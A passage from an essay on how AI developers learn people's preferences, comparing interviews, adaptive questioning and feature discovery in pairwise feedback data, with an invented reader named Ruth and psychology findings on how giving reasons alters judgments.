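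Questioning participants often gave GPT-4 more useful information than their descriptions or labels did. Participants also found that answering questions took less effort, and the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. For example, someone who says she enjoys articles about tennis may follow the tournaments or want to improve her serve, and one more question can settle which. But people judged the test articles one at a time, so a model could predict their judgments well without any information about whether they wanted a varied selection.

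More recent work tries to ask fewer questions. The system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user about 5 of 15 criteria, choosing the questions whose answers should reveal the most about the whole profile. For example, if a user rejects a conversational tone, the system may next ask about formal definitions.

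Bose and colleagues scored the resulting replies on a scale where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is a reply written using the user's full profile. Their system averaged 80.8, while a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5. Asking nothing and assuming that every user had the average profile scored about 75.5, so their system's questions added only about five points.

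This test used simulated users and criteria fixed in advance. Such a system can quickly learn whether someone wants humour in an explanation, but it cannot discover a value missing from its list of criteria. Bose and colleagues also say that it does not help people form preferences they have not yet considered.

### A reader who wants variety

An invented example shows what an interview might add. Ruth works in housing policy and reads articles on her phone. The interviewer asks about a week when she enjoyed her reading, and she remembers one that included deep-sea fish, a court case in Brazil and the history of the zip. Asked what she noticed in a worse week, she says that by the fourth article on housing she was skimming, because she knew where it was going. The interviewer then checks whether variety is only a means to something else, such as doing well in quizzes. Ruth says no, she likes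 being a person who is curious about things outside her job. Her card might look like this:

*Reading beyond my own field: keep my reading wide without giving up quality.*

- Subjects I have not read about this week
- Moments when I start skimming because I can guess the rest
- Articles that leave me with a question I had never thought to ask

Now suppose the app offers her a choice on Monday between an article on rents and one on deep-sea fish. She picks the one on rents, and the app records the two articles and her choice. On Thursday, after she has read three articles on housing, it offers a similar pair and she picks the one on fish. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these two choices, without her recent reading, would give the two subjects equal scores.

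Suppose an article on rents is worth 8 to Ruth when she has read nothing on housing that week, the fish article is worth 6, and each housing article she has read takes 1 point off the next. She would prefer the rents article on Monday, by 8 to 6, but the fish article on Thursday, by 6 to 5, after three housing articles. The card would lead an engineer to give the model a record of her week's reading, but it wouldn't show the size of the penalty. If each article took off only 0.1 points, Ruth would still prefer the rents article on Thursday, by 7.7 to 6, and she could have given the same interview.

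As in Flanigan and Si's priority-aware learning, the app would still need comparisons, made after different weeks of reading or between whole reading lists, to learn the size of the penalty. Choices can also show that a card is too flattering. If Ruth describes herself as curious about everything but opens only housing articles, that is a reason to doubt the description, or at least to ask her about it.

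### Recovering reasons from comparisons

Developers already have millions of comparisons from people they can't interview. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search such data for features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, without specifying the features in advance (*What's In My Human Feedback?*).

The method converts the two answers in each pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct its input from a few active features, represents these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

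On average across seven datasets, the features captured about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that a reward model achieved from the full text. This result can't be compared directly with the 57% that stated criteria reached for short stories in Spangher and colleagues' study, because the tasks differ too much.

The features show that different groups of raters reward different things. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Jokes helped on Reddit but hurt in a dataset Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those requests,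 but a reward model might learn to avoid the subject even where it matters.

Once a feature has a description, a developer can decide whether to keep it. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 LMArena judgments in which people had mostly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Training a reward model on the corrected data raised the share of test cases in which it chose the safe answer from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%. The model's other abilities did not decline noticeably.

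The method can find a preference only for something that differs between the two answers. Ruth's wish for a varied week would not appear, because neither article contains it.

The features also did little to help predict individual raters' choices. The most divisive feature was whether an answer used paragraphs or bullet points. Most raters preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each rater's own weight for this feature from 16 of her conversations raised the AUC for predicting her other choices by at most 1.1%. Movva and colleagues deliberately personalised only harmless formatting preferences, and they accept that less transparent methods may improve predictions more.

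Some raters had explained their choices in writing. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. The raters were therefore often describing real differences between the answers, but those differences may not have caused their choices, since a feature can be active in a pair without influencing the rater.

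Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o guess the reasons behind 18,319 choices between chatbot replies. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which they grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data, of which clarity, thoroughness and accuracy were the most common. These 21 contain more than 89% of the 4,469 preferences. In the summary, they describe this as capturing more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals", but the figure doesn't measure how well the categories predict anyone's choices.

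As a check, 50 people were shown some of the choices and asked what might explain them, and they selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But other people had made the choices, so the 50 were judging which reasons sounded plausible. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain even their own choices this way. The 1% threshold also removes rare preferences, which may include much of what makes one person's taste different from another's. And since each conversation contained only one reply from each chatbot, nobody could have objected to a chatbot repeating an earlier reply.

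### What a defender of preferences can answer

Tan and colleagues give a theoretical argument for studying the reasoning behind choices. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the standards against each other where she can, and then decides. A preference records only the decision. Sometimes the second step fails. A person choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal, and a single score cannot represent that.

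A defender of preference learning can reply that a utility function can score a whole sequence of events, not just one item at a time, and so can account for a wish for variety or a promise kept. Tan and colleagues agree, but object that such functions can explain any behavior. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples better, or she may value only that exact sequence. The defender can rule out the second explanation by allowing only simple functions, such as one with a single penalty for repetition, which would be enough for Ruth.

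This is a good answer, though someone still has to choose the penalty. Edelman and colleagues point out that nobody can ask about every possible comparison, so choosing which ones to ask about already requires some theory of what people value. Interviews are one way to get that theory. The defender can respond that interviews rest on theories too, and that observing people's choices can show which theory is wrong. Li and colleagues' experiment used people's answers for this purpose. The two sides are therefore closer on variety than they first appear. They disagree more about conflicts that no score can settle, and about whether a choice made out of addiction should count at all.

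### When giving reasons changes the judgment

Psychology research suggests that asking people to explain their preferences in an interview may change the preferences they report, and better questions may not fix this. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had college students taste five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, and the other group just rated them. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for those who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did.

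In a second experiment, students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons, and those who considered every attribute of every course, made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons find ones that are easy to think of, then adjust their judgment to fit them. If this happens in an interview, the card describes a judgment that the interview helped to create. Tacit values seem especially vulnerable to this, since the considerations that matter most may be the hardest to put into words.

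Proponents could reply that agreement with experts is not the same as enjoyment, and that a student may have good reason to like a jam the experts ranked low. They could also point out that Klingefjord and colleagues' interviewer asks about past choices and what people noticed, whereas the students were analysing a taste they had only just experienced. Remembering may disturb a judgment less. But Ruth could rebuild her memory of a good week from a theory about the kind of reader she is. Letting her edit the card gives limited protection, because she will keep a wrong reason if it sounds right to her.

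Tan and colleagues suggest a different defence, that reasons can justify what people do even if they don't cause it. If a system should follow what people endorse on reflection, a judgment that changes during an interview may have improved. This is convincing when someone realises that she doesn't want to spend her evenings scrolling, but much less so when she is judging jam, where there may be nothing to get right except how much she enjoys it. Ruth's wish for variety in her reading could be of either kind, depending on whether she wants to become a broader reader or only to avoid boredom.

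Experiments could show how much interviews change people's judgments. Li and colleagues' participants judged the test cases after being questioned, so if the questions altered their preferences, the predictions were scored against the altered ones. A researcher could instead collect Ruth's choices for a month, interview her, and check whether the card predicts the choices she made before the interview. A researcher could also interview a random half of a group of readers, then compare the two halves to see whether the interview changed what people read afterwards and whether they enjoyed it more.
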